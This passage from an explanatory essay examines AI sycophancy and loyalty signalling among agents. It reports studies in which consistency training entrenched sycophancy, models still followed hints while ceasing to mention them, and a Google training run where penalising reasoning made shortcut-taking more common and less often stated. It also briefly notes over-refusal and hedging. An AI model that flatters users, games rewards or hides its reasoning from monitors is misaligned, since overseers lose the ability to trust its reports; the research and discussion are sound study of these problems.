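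This only helps if the model answers the plain question correctly. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tried the method on models that were already sycophantic. They had trained these models to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, and the models had learned to confirm wrong answers too. Training them to match activations increased sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points. Training them to match words increased it by an average of 10.0 points, although it fell in 7 of those 20 runs.

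The same two methods reduced reward hacking, which is cheating to get a high score, by 55.2 and 48.5 points in other models. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays the same when the prompt changes, such as agreeing with the user, and weakens behaviour that varies, such as cheating. Across all their methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 base models but hardly changed in the versions that Meta had already trained to be assistants. Africa and Mani recommend dealing with sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterwards.

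Consistency training might help an agent that makes an absurd claim only when a team is listening. If the agent makes the claim out of habit, even to a private grader, the training might make it more likely to do so.

Consistency training can also hide the problem. It trains a model to answer a question containing a hint as it would answer the same question without one. Since the answer to the plain question doesn't mention a hint, the model learns not to mention it. Imran and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B. After standard consistency training, both models still sometimes switched to the wrong answer a hint suggested, apparently because of the hint, but they mentioned it much less often when they did.

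Their alternative bases the reward only on how often a model chooses the suggested option. For example, if the model chooses it 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without, training pushes the 40% towards 5%, and what the model writes about the hint doesn't affect the reward. When the researchers tested kinds of hint that they hadn't used in training, the new method reduced the hints' influence as much as the standard one did for Llama, and more for GPT-OSS. Neither model became significantly less likely to mention those hints. However, GPT-OSS mentioned the kind of hint used in training less often than before, so the method didn't solve the problem completely. Both models were small, and all the questions were multiple-choice.

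### What resisting pressure can cost

An easier measure is to add an instruction against deferring to the user. Similar instructions reduced agents' bias towards peers like themselves, as described earlier. But Shapira and colleagues, who found that models deferred to users even when the users couldn't see the answers, also found that such instructions have a drawback.

They tested the instructions on four frontier models and two smaller ones. On the smaller models they also tried steering the activations. Both measures made models less likely to adopt a user's suggestion, but also less likely to adopt the same suggestion from a reliable source, such as a textbook. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 among the frontier models and 0.90 among the smaller ones. In half of the questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the suggestion was correct, so the measures also prevented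 some warranted changes of answer.

Models also differed in this way without any special instructions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But Opus 5 also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A test that measured only deference to users would have made Opus 5 look much better than Sonnet 5.

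A programming agent that has learned to disregard its teammates might ignore one that finds a mistake in the log. Developers should therefore test an agent with both an unsupported boast about the software and a documented correction, and check that it rejects the first and accepts the second. Shapira and colleagues think teaching agents to tell the two apart will probably require targeted training, and nobody has yet shown how to do it.

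### Punishing words instead of motives

An accident at Google suggests that if developers penalise absurd statements but still reward loyalty, agents could keep signalling loyalty in less obvious ways. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. By the end of training, according to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the reasoning used words related to such shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions had become 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

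In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is probably why it stopped mentioning them in the other run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

This is only an analogy, since the model was solving tasks and had no group to impress. But if an applicant loses reward for writing "the software has never failed" and still gains 20 by proving its loyalty, it might similarly learn to prove it in a way the penalty doesn't cover.

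The analogy is imperfect because a shortcut still works when kept secret, whereas a private code phrase would lose the applicant no clients and so prove nothing. The more worrying substitute is another public statement that clients dislike, such as an insult to a rival team. The marketplace could penalise insults too, but applicants could then find something else, for as long as teams reward it.

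### Allowing partisanship with a label

Some displays of allegiance are harmless or useful, so a rule against all of them would do damage. A novelist may want a speech by a flat-earther, a campaign may want a persuasive leaflet, and a teacher may want several agents to defend different views. Phan and colleagues argue that a strong stance is not necessarily a bias. Someone who dislikes all animals equally isn't biased against cats. Phan and colleagues worry about unequal treatment. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity when asked, but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam. A ban on taking sides would encourage the refusals and hedging that their second judge was meant to prevent.

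A rule could instead let an agent speak for a side as long as everyone who sees the statement also sees a label marking it as role-play or advocacy. The agent would still have to give its own estimate to anyone who asked, and teams and raters would give it no credit for the position. A label is enough for a story about software that never fails, but an advertisement that makes the same claim should also show the software's logged failure rate, because a client may rely on the claim.

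Labels also weaken the signal. If clients know that an operator assigned a position to an agent, they have little reason to think less of the agent for stating it. The costs of 4 and 15 then fall towards zero, and the claim becomes cheap talk. The fine had the opposite effect, since it raised the costs and made the claim informative.

Teams that still want proof of loyalty could ask applicants to make the claim without the label. The marketplace should therefore attach the label itself, based on the job the operator has assigned, so that applicants can't show commitment by leaving it off.
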